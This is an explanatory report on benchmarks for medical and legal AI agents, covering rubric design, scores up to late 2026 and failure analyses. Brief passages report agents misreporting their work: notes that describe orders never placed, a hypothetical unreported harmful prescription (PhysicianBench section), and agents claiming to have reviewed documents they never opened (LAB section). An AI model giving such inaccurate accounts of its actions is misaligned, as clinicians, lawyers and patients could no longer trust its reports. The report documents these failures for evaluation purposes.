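The adjustment is an improvement but crude. It penalizes a needless disclaimer at the same rate as a necessary warning, although the warning may earn enough rubric points to offset the penalty. And because OpenAI derived the rates from its own models, they may be too high or too low for other companies' models, whose additional text may be more or less useful.

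### BigLaw Bench

Legal IT Insider's *The Gen AI LLM benchmarking war starts here* describes how Harvey turned time entries, the records that lawyers at large firms keep of their work, into tasks for a model. The rubrics give points for what an answer must contain and deduct points for hallucinations (made-up facts or sources), irrelevant material, toxic language, and the wrong tone or length.

Harvey says it deducts points for errors because a lawyer needs time to correct them, which makes an otherwise complete draft less useful. As in HealthBench, the score is the sum of positive and negative points divided by the total positive points available. The rubric can also include deductions for an answer of the wrong length, so a lawyer can decide that one task needs a long memo and another a single paragraph. This is more precise than a fixed penalty per character, but an expert has to make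 the decision for every task.

Harvey interprets the score as the percentage of lawyer-quality work that the model completes. This interpretation is too generous when the missing part is essential, since a lawyer would have to review the whole draft to find what is missing. Harvey's later work also suggests that usefulness does not rise evenly with the score. For BigLaw Bench: Research, a 2026 extension in which models search for legal sources and answer with citations, Snorkel AI says answers become unhelpful below 60% completion.

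Harvey's *BigLaw Bench* (2024) includes a separate "source score", which measures how well an answer links its factual statements to the documents they came from. At launch, Harvey's product scored 68%, GPT-4o 24% and Claude 3.5 8%, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Harvey Launches Legal GenAI Evaluation System* (2024). Harvey designed both the measure and the winning product, and the general models may have lacked a feature for citing passages. The low scores are therefore weak evidence about how well those models understood the documents, though poorly sourced answers are still harder for a lawyer to check.

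Because most of BigLaw Bench is private, outsiders cannot check its rubrics.

### PRBench

*PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025) contains a much larger set of legal rubrics. A team at the data company Scale AI recruited 182 professionals to write 500 legal and 600 financial tasks. Everyone who worked on the legal part has a law degree. The professionals wrote questions that they or their clients would really ask, and 47% of the legal questions take the point of view of someone without legal expertise. About 30% of all the tasks are conversations with several turns, and, as in HealthBench, the rubric covers only the final reply.

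The legal tasks have 9,092 criteria, with between 10 and 30 for each task. An expert first chose one of six levels of severity and then a number of points within it:

| Level | Points | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Critically important | +8 to +10 | Without it, the answer fails to address the question |
| Important | +4 to +7 | Makes the answer considerably better |
| Slightly important | +1 to +3 | Nice to have |
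| Slightly detrimental | −1 to −3 | Minor error or irrelevant tangent |
| Detrimental | −4 to −7 | Significant error, but the answer is still broadly valid |
| Critically detrimental | −8 to −10 | Makes the answer invalid, harmful or unethical |

These descriptions make it easier to assign points consistently, but they also show a weakness in the formula. The benchmark defines an answer with a critically detrimental error as invalid, yet the answer loses at most ten points for that error and can still get a respectable score.

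One criterion deducts points for discussing Section 355 of the US tax code in a case where it is irrelevant. Such criteria make it harder to gain points by mentioning every rule that might apply. Finally, independent experts reviewed the rubrics and agreed with 93.9% of the criteria.

Twenty models took the test in November 2025, and OpenAI's o4-mini graded the answers. The best legal score was 0.50, and the best on the 250 hardest legal tasks was 0.37. Akyürek and colleagues had picked those tasks because the same models did badly on them, so a low score was expected.

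Overall scores also hid large differences between models in particular categories. On international and corporate tax law, GPT-5 scored 0.64 and Grok 4 scored 0.16. Grok 4 Fast, a related model, did best at disclosing risks and ethical problems but was more than 10% behind GPT-5 on correct procedure. A law firm would do better to look at scores in the categories that match its work.

Web search raised o3's score on the hardest legal tasks from 0.352 to 0.398 but lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 0.297 to 0.255. Akyürek and colleagues found that models that did worse with search tended to rely too much on outside sources and failed to put together a coherent answer. Each score comes from a single run, so the smaller differences between scores with and without search may be due to chance.

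PRBench does not adjust scores for length but reports the average length next to the score. Replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open model GPT OSS 120B were nearly twice as long as those of the highest-scoring models, so length alone was not enough for a top score.

### What the criteria reward in each field

Both sets of rubrics reward accuracy, completeness and honesty about uncertainty. They differ most in what they expect when the question lacks an important fact. HealthBench has 594 conversations that test whether a model recognises such gaps and asks about them. In law, the most important missing fact is often the jurisdiction. For PRBench, Akyürek and colleagues encouraged their experts to hint at it in the question, partly because this made it easier to agree on the right answer. A model given that hint does not have to ask which law applies. PRBench is therefore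 a better test of whether a model knows a jurisdiction's law than of whether it would notice that the jurisdiction is missing.

HealthBench also tests whether a reply treats an emergency as urgent. A reply about chest pain may need to open with advice to call an ambulance, and an excellent explanation of possible causes will not make up for leaving that advice out. PRBench has no category for emergencies. Legal deadlines can also be urgent, since missing one can end a claim, and they would fit most naturally under PRBench's category for correct procedure.

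In law, more of the marks depend on how an answer reaches its conclusion than in medicine. PRBench has separate categories for stating the law accurately and for applying it to the facts, and BigLaw Bench checks whether statements can be traced to a source. HealthBench groups medical correctness under accuracy and puts more emphasis on suiting the answer to the user, with 919 conversations that test whether the response matches their level of knowledge.

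Presentation matters in both fields, but for different reasons. According to *BigLaw Bench*, an unofficial guide to Harvey's benchmarks, the rubrics score the structure of an answer as well as its substance. Structure matters in law because a lawyer may send a well-structured draft to a client after light editing. In HealthBench, clear wording matters because the patient may act on the reply without anyone else reading it.

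Someone who asks about public benefits may need a follow-up question about a missing fact such as household size, a warning about a deadline, the right local rule, and plain language. A rubric copied from medicine or law would cover only some of these.

### Scores from 2025 to late 2026

Raw scores on the original HealthBench rose quickly during the first year covered by OpenAI's launch charts. GPT-4o scored 32.0, o1 41.8 and o3 59.8, and GPT-5 with reasoning reached 67.2 in August 2025. OpenAI also reported 57.6 for gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and run.

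These figures are not comparable with later ones because OpenAI switched to an updated version of the test software in April 2026. It also recalculated the scores of earlier models, giving GPT-5 a raw score of 63.1 and an adjusted score of 57.7. The table combines the April figures with those from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which the company corrected on 22 September after finding a mistake in its settings.

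| Model | HealthBench, raw | HealthBench, adjusted | Professional, raw | Professional, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 60.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 64.7 |

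Since GPT-5, the adjusted score has barely moved on HealthBench but has risen by 18.5 points on HealthBench Professional. OpenAI believes that HealthBench is close to a noise ceiling, the point at which the remaining lost marks reflect disagreement or errors in the rubrics more than faults in the answers. It also says that gains on HealthBench Professional predict gains on its private health tests much better than gains on HealthBench do. Because those tests are private, outsiders cannot rule out that the two scores diverged because OpenAI concentrated on the kinds of task that HealthBench Professional contains.

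Cheaper models have also improved. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, available to free users since May 2026, performs about as well as the company's leading models of the time on a combination of health tests.

Other companies' models are close behind. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement from September 2026, gives adjusted HealthBench Professional scores of 60.9 for Claude Fable 5, 58.1 for Claude Fable 5.1, 56.4 for Claude Opus 5 and 52.1 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. In April, the best competitor score was 47.0, from Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI ran the Claude models itself. When Anthropic's safeguards blocked requests to Fable 5.1, those requests went to Opus 5 instead, so the 58.1 partly reflects Opus 5's answers and is weak evidence that Fable 5.1 is worse than Fable 5. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026.

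A different judge can also change the results considerably. Inspect Evals ran 250 HealthBench conversations with GPT-4o mini as the judge and got 50.5% for o3, compared with the 60% OpenAI had reported. On HealthBench Hard, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 20.5% with this judge and 2% in OpenAI's original results. The standard error was about two percentage points, so chance cannot explain the gap. Anyone reporting a HealthBench score should name the judge and the HealthBench version, and say whether the score includes the length adjustment.

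Legal scores have risen too. General models scored about 60% on BigLaw Bench in the generation of GPT-4o and 90% in the generation of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, according to Harvey's *Expanding Big Law Bench*. In between, Google (2025) reported 85.02% for a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in May 2025. Harvey responded to the high scores by adding harder sets of tasks, such as the research extension.

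Models of GPT-5's generation also led on PRBench, where the best legal score was 50%. Both benchmarks use rubrics written by lawyers, deduct points for errors and divide the total by the positive points available, so the scoring formula does not explain the 40-point gap. The difference must lie in the tasks, the judges and how much the experts required of an answer, so the same model could score 90% on one legal benchmark and 50% on another.

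## Agents working in patient records

A HealthBench conversation contains all the information the model gets about the patient. A doctor with the same question at work usually starts with a record that goes back years, most of it irrelevant to the problem. The doctor has to find the relevant results, decide what they mean, place orders and write a note that colleagues can follow. An agent doing this work can fail at any step, and an early mistake carries over into later ones. For example, an agent that doesn't check a patient's kidney function may choose an unsafe dose, even if it then orders the dose correctly and documents it clearly.

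An order that an agent places in a patient's record may reach a pharmacy before anyone has read the reasoning behind it, whereas a bad chat reply does harm only if somebody acts on it. Benchmark builders therefore need a test record system that agents can change without affecting real patients.

### Why a FHIR test record resembles a hospital's

The FHIR standard divides a record into small entries of fixed types. A diagnosis is a "Condition", a blood test or blood pressure reading is an "Observation", a prescription is a "MedicationRequest", and an order for a scan or a referral is a "ServiceRequest". Each type has set fields, and standard codes identify the contents, so a program can search for potassium results by their code. Programs read entries with GET requests and add new ones with POST requests.

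A benchmark builder can set up a free FHIR server, load it with patient records and have an agent send it the kinds of requests that a hospital system from Epic or Oracle Health, two of the largest vendors, would accept.

The agent also has to search thoroughly. In the adrenal task from PhysicianBench, Claude Opus 4.6 searched for the patient's diagnoses and got 20 entries, the limit it had set. A second search with a higher limit returned 47, so an agent that stopped after the first search would have missed more than half of the entries.

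### Simulated patients, single orders and questions about records

In AgentClinic, an early interactive benchmark, the model plays a doctor and must question a simulated patient over several turns to get the facts that an exam question would supply. There is no record system. Liu and colleagues note that diagnostic accuracy in this format can drop to a tenth of its level on static questions. AgentClinic tests only diagnosis, so the model never prescribes a drug or refers the patient to a specialist.

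*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) gives models 300 tasks written by clinicians and a FHIR server with the records of 100 patients. Most tasks take one step, such as looking up a laboratory value or placing an order. According to *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), which reuses the benchmark, only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order, and the server acknowledges orders without saving them. The grader therefore applies its rules to the agent's request. This works for a single order, but an agent cannot look up its order to check that it was placed, or use it in a later step.

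When MedAgentBench launched, the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed 69.67% of its tasks, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Develops Real-World Benchmarks for Healthcare AI Agents*. By July 2026, the best general model reported in *Cura 1T* (2026) completed 93.7%, and Cura 1T itself, a model tuned for health care, completed 94.0%. The benchmark is therefore nearly saturated. Before tuning, Cura's base model often identified the right action but sent an order with a missing field or a wrong code. The later gains came partly from better training and partly from the developers fixing a fault in their test set-up.

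FHIR-AgentBench contains 2,931 questions that an agent answers by searching patient records, without changing them. It scores the search and the answer separately, which helps to distinguish a failed search from a misreading.

Two benchmarks from the summer of 2026 test abilities that these designs leave out. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) combines talking to a simulated patient with searching a FHIR record. In *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), agents audit past care, and some records do not contain enough evidence for a conclusion. Every system tested gave a definite verdict in some cases where it should have declined.

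### Building PhysicianBench from specialist consultations

Liu and colleagues at Stanford released PhysicianBench in May 2026 with 100 tasks that each require many steps. Agents average about 27 tool calls per task, and the harness stops them at 100 calls.

The team started from 185 written consultations between primary care doctors and specialists. They kept cases that needed at least two steps of reasoning and several kinds of data, and rewrote some so that the agent does not always play the consulted specialist. In 34 tasks the agent works up a disease or an unexpected finding, in 27 it plans treatment, in 26 it prescribes, and in 13 it interprets test results or written imaging reports. The tasks are spread unevenly across 21 specialties, with ten each in endocrinology and hematology but only one each in oncology and rheumatology.

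To protect privacy, the team dropped some diagnoses and drugs from the records and added plausible but irrelevant ones. This also makes it harder for an agent to guess a task's purpose from the diagnoses and drugs in the record.

A language model helped draft the instruction, the reference solution and the checkpoints for each task. A physician then spent about 20 minutes comparing the draft with the record and working through a checklist that covered whether the instruction was clear, the reasoning was sound and the recommendations were safe. A language model turned the physician's comments into specific edits, and physicians approved or rejected each edit on a screen that showed the text before and after. Rejected edits led to another round, and tasks needed at least two rounds on average.

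Eleven physicians with five to twelve years of experience took part. Eight work in internal medicine, and none is a gynecologist or a urologist, although seven tasks come from those two fields. Liu and colleagues reply that a specialist had already answered every case, so the reviewers only had to check that the task stayed faithful to that answer. That is a reasonable defence of the recommendations but a weaker one of the checkpoints, because someone has to decide which parts of a specialist's advice are essential, and a reviewer from another field may find that hard to judge.

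### Checking the record after the agent has finished

PhysicianBench has 670 checkpoints, between five and nine per task. *InclusionMed* counts them by type.

| Type of checkpoint | Number | What the agent must do |
|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | 103 | Find the facts that the decision depends on |
| Clinical reasoning | 356 | Interpret them and choose a course of action |
| Action execution | 112 | Create the right orders in the record |
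| Documentation | 99 | Write a complete and safe note |

Every run starts with a fresh copy of the server, which saves whatever the agent creates. The code that later checks the orders ignores entries from before the task began, so the agent cannot get credit for an old prescription. The answer key can accept a range of answers, such as any suitable dose of a high-intensity statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol.

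Hybrid graders check values that have one correct answer but can appear anywhere in a note, such as the CHA₂DS₂-VASc score, which estimates stroke risk in people with an irregular heartbeat. Code calculates the score from the patient's age, sex and diagnoses, a language model finds the score in the agent's note, and code compares the two. An LLM judge grades the remaining reasoning and documentation against a rubric that lists the required elements and their correct values.

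PhysicianBench improves on MedAgentBench mainly by checking the patient record. An agent's note may describe an order the agent never placed, and even a correct request may fail to reach the record, so only the record shows what a pharmacist or referral clerk would receive.

Code that checks for expected orders can easily miss unexpected ones. If an agent adds a harmful prescription and leaves it out of the note, it may lose no points unless a checkpoint specifically rules out that prescription. A benefits agency that tested an agent on case files would have the same problem detecting changes that nobody had asked for.

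### The adrenal task, checkpoint by checkpoint

Claude Opus 4.6 passed two of the adrenal task's six checkpoints. Liu and colleagues describe a failure of each of the four types, and the reasoning failure was getting the form of the disease wrong. By elimination, the two checkpoints it passed must be the new dose and the contingency plan.

| Checkpoint | Grader | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieve the cause of the condition, current doses, hormone results, blood pressure and heart rate | Hybrid | Failed |
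| Recognise that 15 mg of hydrocortisone a day is a low dose, link it to her symptoms, and name the right form of the disease | LLM judge | Failed |
| Propose specific new morning and evening doses, with reasons | LLM judge | Passed |
| Create a cardiology referral | Code | Failed |
| State what to do if she does not improve | LLM judge | Passed |
| Write a complete plan without unsafe advice, such as fludrocortisone for the secondary form | LLM judge | Failed |

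After a series of searches by diagnosis code found nothing, the agent opened a telephone note from 2 June that recorded the patient's secondary adrenal insufficiency and its cause. The agent called the note "very informative" in its next message, but it then wrote a plan that incorrectly gave her diagnosis as primary adrenal insufficiency. It had made 44 tool calls by the end, so a lack of searching doesn't explain the error.

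The failed referral is less clear-cut. Liu and colleagues describe it as an urgent referral that the agent wrote down but never ordered. In the part of the plan they print, however, the agent recommends cardiology only if her blood pressure is still poorly controlled after four to six weeks. If the agent meant to wait, it had no reason to place the order yet. It still fails the checkpoint, because the reviewers wanted a referral now, but its mistake would be one of clinical judgement rather than execution. Code that checks for a missing order can't distinguish between these two kinds of mistake.

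### Results in May 2026

Liu and colleagues ran each of twelve models three times on every task. The scores below are all-pass rates for a single attempt, averaged over the three runs.

| Model | Tasks completed | Tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 46.3% | 41.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 31.7% | 25.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 29.3% | 16.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 27.7% | 39.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.0% | 22.3 |
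| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open) | 18.7% | 35.3 |
| Kimi-K2.6 (open) | 17.0% | 42.4 |
| MiMo-v2.5-Pro | 16.7% | 29.5 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 13.7% | 28.0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 8.7% | 29.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.0% | 30.4 |
| Grok 4.20 | 5.3% | 16.7 |

Success in one attempt did not guarantee success in the next: GPT-5.5 completed only 28% of the tasks consistently across runs.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 43.6% of the interpretation tasks but only 21.0% of those on treatment planning. GPT-5.5 was more even, completing 54.9% of the workup tasks and 40.7% of those on treatment planning. Differences between specialties are much harder to interpret because some specialties have very few tasks. Cardiology has six, so one task changes the score by almost 17 percentage points.

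Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5's runs with those of Claude Opus 4.6 to find out why GPT-5.5 was so far ahead. Opus sometimes contradicted the record. In one case it wrote that a patient was not taking an acid-reducing drug, although pantoprazole was on the medication list. GPT-5.5 more often quoted data from the record and covered every item that a checkpoint required, such as a full set of laboratory tests. On the tasks where it did better, GPT-5.5 also made many more tool calls. Extra calls don't guarantee success, though, since Kimi-K2.6 made as many as GPT-5.5 and completed far fewer tasks.

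### Where the agents fail

On average, 50.4% of the failed checkpoints tested clinical reasoning, 18.8% actions, 18.4% documentation and 12.4% data retrieval. Liu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is the main bottleneck. But 53% of all checkpoints test reasoning, so an agent that failed every type equally often would also have about half its failures in reasoning. The failure rate within each type is more informative. For the ten best models in *InclusionMed*, the median failure rate was highest for actions (17.4%), followed by documentation (14.6%), reasoning (12.8%) and retrieval (4.9%).

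Liu and colleagues also sorted the failures of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 by cause. Outright wrong conclusions, like the one in the adrenal task, were rare. More often, the agent's approach was right but it left out something the rubric required, such as a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning. Some of these omissions would matter to a patient and others probably would not, but each one fails the whole task. A score of 46% therefore does not mean the agent gave bad advice in the other 54% of cases.

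In most action failures, the agent described the right order in its note but never placed it. This should be among the easier faults to fix, because software could compare the note with the record before the agent finishes. Most documentation failures followed from earlier mistakes, such as a wrong diagnosis that the agent repeated in the note.

### Later models

*InclusionMed* ran newer models on PhysicianBench with the benchmark's own harness and published the results in November 2026. The table lists the ten models with the highest overall scores in that project.

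| Model | Tasks completed | Failed reasoning checkpoints | Failed action checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62% | 9.6% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 12.6% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59% | 10.1% | 13.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 55% | 11.2% | 12.5% |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 53% | 11.2% | 15.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 47% | 12.9% | 26.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 46% | 14.9% | 19.6% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 41% | 19.1% | 25.9% |
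| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% | 14.9% | 19.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 33% | 15.2% | 22.3% |

The best score rose by about 16 points in six months. Each model ran only once on 100 tasks, so the standard error is about five points and the order of the top three means little. Some companies still clearly improved. Google's best model went from 6% to 59%. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, whose price per token is a small fraction of Claude Fable 5.1's, beat every model from May.

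OpenAI's models did not improve. GPT-6 Astra completed 46% of the tasks, the same as GPT-5.5 in May. Astra is well ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on HealthBench Professional, which grades written answers, and it also failed fewer documentation checkpoints than Fable here, but it failed almost twice as many action checkpoints. A hospital that chose an agent by its score on written answers could therefore easily pick the wrong one.

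### Harnesses and screens

Liu and colleagues' plain harness has only about 300 lines of code. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) tested how much a harness designed for health care could improve performance. Their harness tracks the steps of a task, helps the agent recover from errors and prompts it to verify its changes. With three attempts per task, GPT-5.5's estimated chance of at least one success rose from 38% to 45%, and seven of the eight models improved. Most gains were between two and seven percentage points.

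The same harness raised GPT-5.5 from 31% to 72% on a sample of 20 tasks, but the result on all 100 tasks deserves more weight. With the benchmark's original harness, Tang and Wang got 38% for GPT-5.5 on this measure, whereas Liu and colleagues had reported 57.4%. This unexplained 19-point gap is larger than the gain from the new harness on all 100 tasks, so scores from different teams are hard to compare even when they test the same model on the same benchmark.

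All these agents work through FHIR requests instead of the screens that doctors use. HealthRex, the Stanford group that hosts PhysicianBench, argues in *SimEHR* that such tests leave out much of what users must do in the software, such as finding the right tab, reading a scanned report, noticing a result that nobody flagged, or signing an order instead of leaving it as a draft. SimEHR is the group's simulation of a commercial record system, in which an agent sees only screenshots and acts by clicking, typing and scrolling. HealthRex plans a version of PhysicianBench for it.

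Companies already sell agents that work this way. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (November 2026) describes agents that move between applications to complete jobs such as requesting an insurer's approval for an MRI scan. For a hospital that wants an agent to operate its existing software, a PhysicianBench score is evidence about the agent's clinical decisions but not about its ability to use the software's interface.

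## Agents working on legal files

A lawyer with a new client, like a doctor with an unfamiliar patient, has to find the relevant facts in a pile of documents before giving advice. The lawyer also has to find the applicable law, which may have changed since the last similar case. Each of the main benchmarks for legal agents tests part of this work.

### Lookups and simulated trials in China

*LegalAgentBench* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is an early benchmark for legal agents. It has 300 tasks set in the Chinese legal system and 37 tools. Most of the tools look up facts in databases of companies, court cases, courts and law firms. Three others are for searching legal articles, guiding cases and legal books.

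In one task, an agent must find which courts are in the same area as the Beijing First Intermediate People's Court. It has to look up that court's district, then list the courts there. Code checks the answer for the names of the two correct courts. A "progress rate" also gives credit for naming the district, so an agent that gets only that far scores higher than one that finds nothing.

Li and colleagues generated the questions by chaining lookups, so they could make a task harder by adding a step. GPT-4o, the best model at the time, found 79% of the required keywords overall, with 93% on one-step tasks and 61% on five-step tasks. Most of these tasks need accurate lookups more than legal judgement. Keyword matching also can't detect false statements that the agent adds to a correct answer.

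*Ready Jurist One* (Jia, Yue and colleagues, 2025) tested agents in situations that involve other people. Its benchmark, J1-EVAL, has 508 cases in six scenarios. The agent answers legal questions, advises a client, drafts a complaint, drafts a defence, or acts as the judge in a civil or criminal trial. Another language model plays everyone else, using facts from Chinese court judgments and legal articles.

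J1-EVAL scores procedure as well as outcome. A civil trial has five stages: preparation, investigation, debate, mediation and decision. The agent gets credit for a stage only if it carries out every required action. Other scores cover the agent's judgment, its reasoning and the statutes it cites. Procedure matters because a trial is unfair if the judge never asks the defendant for a statement, even if the verdict is correct. Many benefits agencies have a similar duty to hear from a claimant before stopping payments.

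None of the 17 agents, which ran on models from 2024 and 2025, reached 60% overall. Claude 3.7 did best, averaging 62.3% on outcomes and 50.2% on process. GPT-4o scored 87.0% for following procedure in civil trials but 28.5% for its judgments. DeepSeek-R1 gave the most accurate yes-or-no answers in the question-answering scenario, yet it almost never completed a stage of a trial.

Jia and colleagues conclude that following procedure is necessary for a precise judgment. Process and outcome scores tend to rise together, partly because an agent that abandons a trial never delivers a judgment. But the correlation is imperfect. Gemma 3 27B scored higher than Qwen3 32B on process (43.3% against 41.2%) but lower on outcomes (51.5% against 56.9%).

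The simulated participants are another weak point. GPT-4o played them in the main experiment and rated the consistency of their behaviour at about 90 to 95 out of 100, while human raters gave them about 75. An agent may therefore lose points because a simulated client behaved oddly.

*DLawBench* (2026) applies the same idea to legal advice. An LLM judge scores both the final memo and whether the agent asked the client the questions a lawyer should have asked.

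### Questions that need live research

In J1-EVAL, the agent cannot look up statutes or earlier cases. *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that Vals AI built to test this kind of research. It has 413 questions on US law, written and reviewed by fifteen practising lawyers. Each question took them about four hours.

The agent can search the web and the free court opinion database CourtListener, read pages, and query the documents it has saved. It has three hours per question. Where the law may change, the question includes a date, and the agent must answer as of that date so that the answer key stays correct.

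One public question concerns a client, a Virginia haulage company, that leased two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The trailers broke down, the manufacturer went bankrupt, and the client stopped paying. The agent must say whether the client may stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the defects. One agent answers no to both on the live results page of Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026). Virginia treats the deal as a finance lease, under which a business must keep paying even if the goods fail, and the business's claims are against the manufacturer.

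An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion in the rubric and its sources pass a check. A single invalid link, or one that does not lead to the authority the agent named, makes the whole answer wrong. On the trailer question, three agents failed for different reasons:

- Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 tool calls and cited eight valid authorities, but missed one of the 12 criteria.
- Kimi K2.6 made 174 tool calls and met every criterion, but cited no authority.
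- Grok 4.3 never searched CourtListener. It cited three authorities and earned 76% of the rubric's points.

Drozdov and colleagues tested thirteen models from the first half of 2026, first with tools and then without. The table lists seven of them.

| Model | All-pass rate with tools | All-pass rate without tools | Tool calls per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 8.7% | 28.7 | $2.97 |
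| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 6.8% | 66.8 | $7.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 7.3% | 52.1 | $2.46 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 29.8% | 2.9% | 52.6 | $0.36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 6.5% | 21.5 | $0.79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 2.9% | 112.3 | $1.74 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 2.2% | 94.4 | $1.90 |

Every model with tools did better than every model without them. Part of the gap may come from the source check, since a model without internet access has to supply web addresses without looking them up. But Claude Opus 4.8's share of rubric points also fell without tools, from 85.4% to 63.0%. Models evidently retain a good deal of law from training, though rarely enough for a complete answer.

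More searching did not make a model more accurate. Kimi K2.6 made almost four times as many tool calls as Claude Opus 4.8 and gave about a third as many correct answers. According to Drozdov and colleagues, the stronger agents spent more effort reading and verifying authorities than repeating searches.

The hardest questions required an agent to reconcile several authorities, such as conflicting rulings or the laws of different states. On average, models answered 20.4% of these correctly, compared with 29.9% of the others, and every model did worse on them. Questions that depend on whether a rule is still valid were about as hard as the average question. Scores also varied widely by field of law, averaging 44.2% for health law and 14.9% for family law. As of 5 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon had the best score on Vals AI's 208 private test questions, at 55.77%.

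### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Legal Research Bench states the client's facts in the question, whereas in Harvey's benchmark, usually called LAB, the agent gets a folder and has to find the facts itself. Harvey advertises about 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas, with over 75,000 criteria. *CS224R Final Writeup*, a student project at Stanford, gives the exact numbers as 1,251 tasks and 74,990 criteria, about 60 per task.

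The tasks cover much of what a large firm delegates to junior lawyers. Examples in *harveyai/lab* (Marten, 2026) include extracting the key terms of a medical consent form, drafting a management services agreement, marking up an engagement letter, and finding problems in the other side's responses to requests for evidence.

Instructions average only 50 words and describe what the partner needs, but not how to produce it. The folder contains a closed set of documents, which can include emails and firm templates as well as contracts, and some of them are irrelevant. Geng and Liu (2026), who ran agents on the whole public set in *Parthenon Law*, report a median of seven source documents per task. That is few compared with the data room of a large takeover, so the difficulty lies more in connecting facts across documents than in the volume of text.

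Harvey could produce so many tasks because it built a system for generating scenarios and documents. LawNext's *Some Thoughts on Harvey's Launch of LAB* (2026) cautions that a company with a large stake in the market decided, with its research partners, what counts as good legal work. Those partners include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose models the benchmark ranks. But Harvey has published the tasks and rubrics, so lawyers can at least point to the criteria they disagree with, which they cannot do with most of BigLaw Bench.

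### The change-of-control memo

In the Crestview task, the agent reviews a folder of contracts and other documents for a $458 million takeover and writes a memo. It must first decide which documents matter besides the eight material contracts. For example, Crestview's annual report and a deferred pay plan may or may not affect the analysis.

The agent then has to find the relevant clause in each contract and work out whether this purchase would trigger it. The contracts define a change of control differently, so the purchase could trigger one clause and not another.

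The memo must open with an executive summary of the risks. An analysis of each contract follows, with a severity rating for each risk and a recommendation for reducing it.

Four to nine of the rubric's 57 criteria apply to each of the nine planted issues. They cover the underlying facts, the severity rating, the money at stake and the recommended action. An agent could notice that the Pinnacle licence would stop being exclusive and still fail the task by underrating the risk or leaving out its cost.

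Some criteria require the agent to combine information from several contracts. Grupen and colleagues mention three: whether the memo calculates the total financial exposure, puts all the consents and waivers the buyer needs on one timeline, and reconciles the conflicting definitions. An agent that summarised each contract perfectly but separately would fail all three.

A partner would probably want the total exposure, because it directly affects the price. The single timeline is more debatable, because a lawyer could give the client the same information by listing each deadline beside its contract. The instruction for *Analyze Change of Control Provisions Across Target's Material Contracts*, a public LAB task on the same subject, is about 25 words long and specifies only a "comprehensive deal team report". A short instruction is realistic, but junior lawyers can ask the partner what the report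 should include or look at the firm's last one. Under LAB's all-pass rule, an agent that guesses the expected layout wrong fails the task, just as it would for missing a major risk.

### First results in May 2026

Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra (2026) published the first scores on 26 May in *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark*. They used held-out tasks with the same mix of work as the public ones. To reduce bias, they had judges from several model families grade each run and averaged the results.

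| Model | All-pass rate, held-out set |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.8% |

Claude Opus 4.7 was also the slowest and most expensive model, at about 22 minutes and $50.90 per task. At its 7.1% pass rate, each memo that met every criterion cost roughly $720, and a firm would still have to pay a lawyer to identify those memos. GPT-5.5 cost about a third as much per task, and Gemini 3.5 Flash finished in under six minutes.

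The cost figures depend heavily on the set-up. Geng and Liu, who used a different harness and medium reasoning effort, estimated that GPT-5.5 cost $1.51 per task on the public set, less than a tenth of what Harvey's figures imply. They had to estimate the cost because the records of those runs do not include the number of tokens billed.

Geng and Liu's agents also met most of the criteria. GPT-5.5 had a criterion pass rate of 79.8% and an all-pass rate of 3.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 82.8% and 11.8%. A lawyer who receives a memo like this has a substantial draft with several gaps but doesn't know where they are. How much time the draft saves depends on how quickly the lawyer can find them, which neither score measures.

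The errors concerned the client's documents more often than the law. When Geng and Liu sorted GPT-5.5's failed criteria by cause, missing facts and wrong or missing numbers and dates made up about 40%, and misuse of a legal rule made up about 10%. The shares are approximate because a quarter of the failed criteria fit no category. Agents sometimes claimed to have covered documents they had never opened.

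### Rankings by practice area

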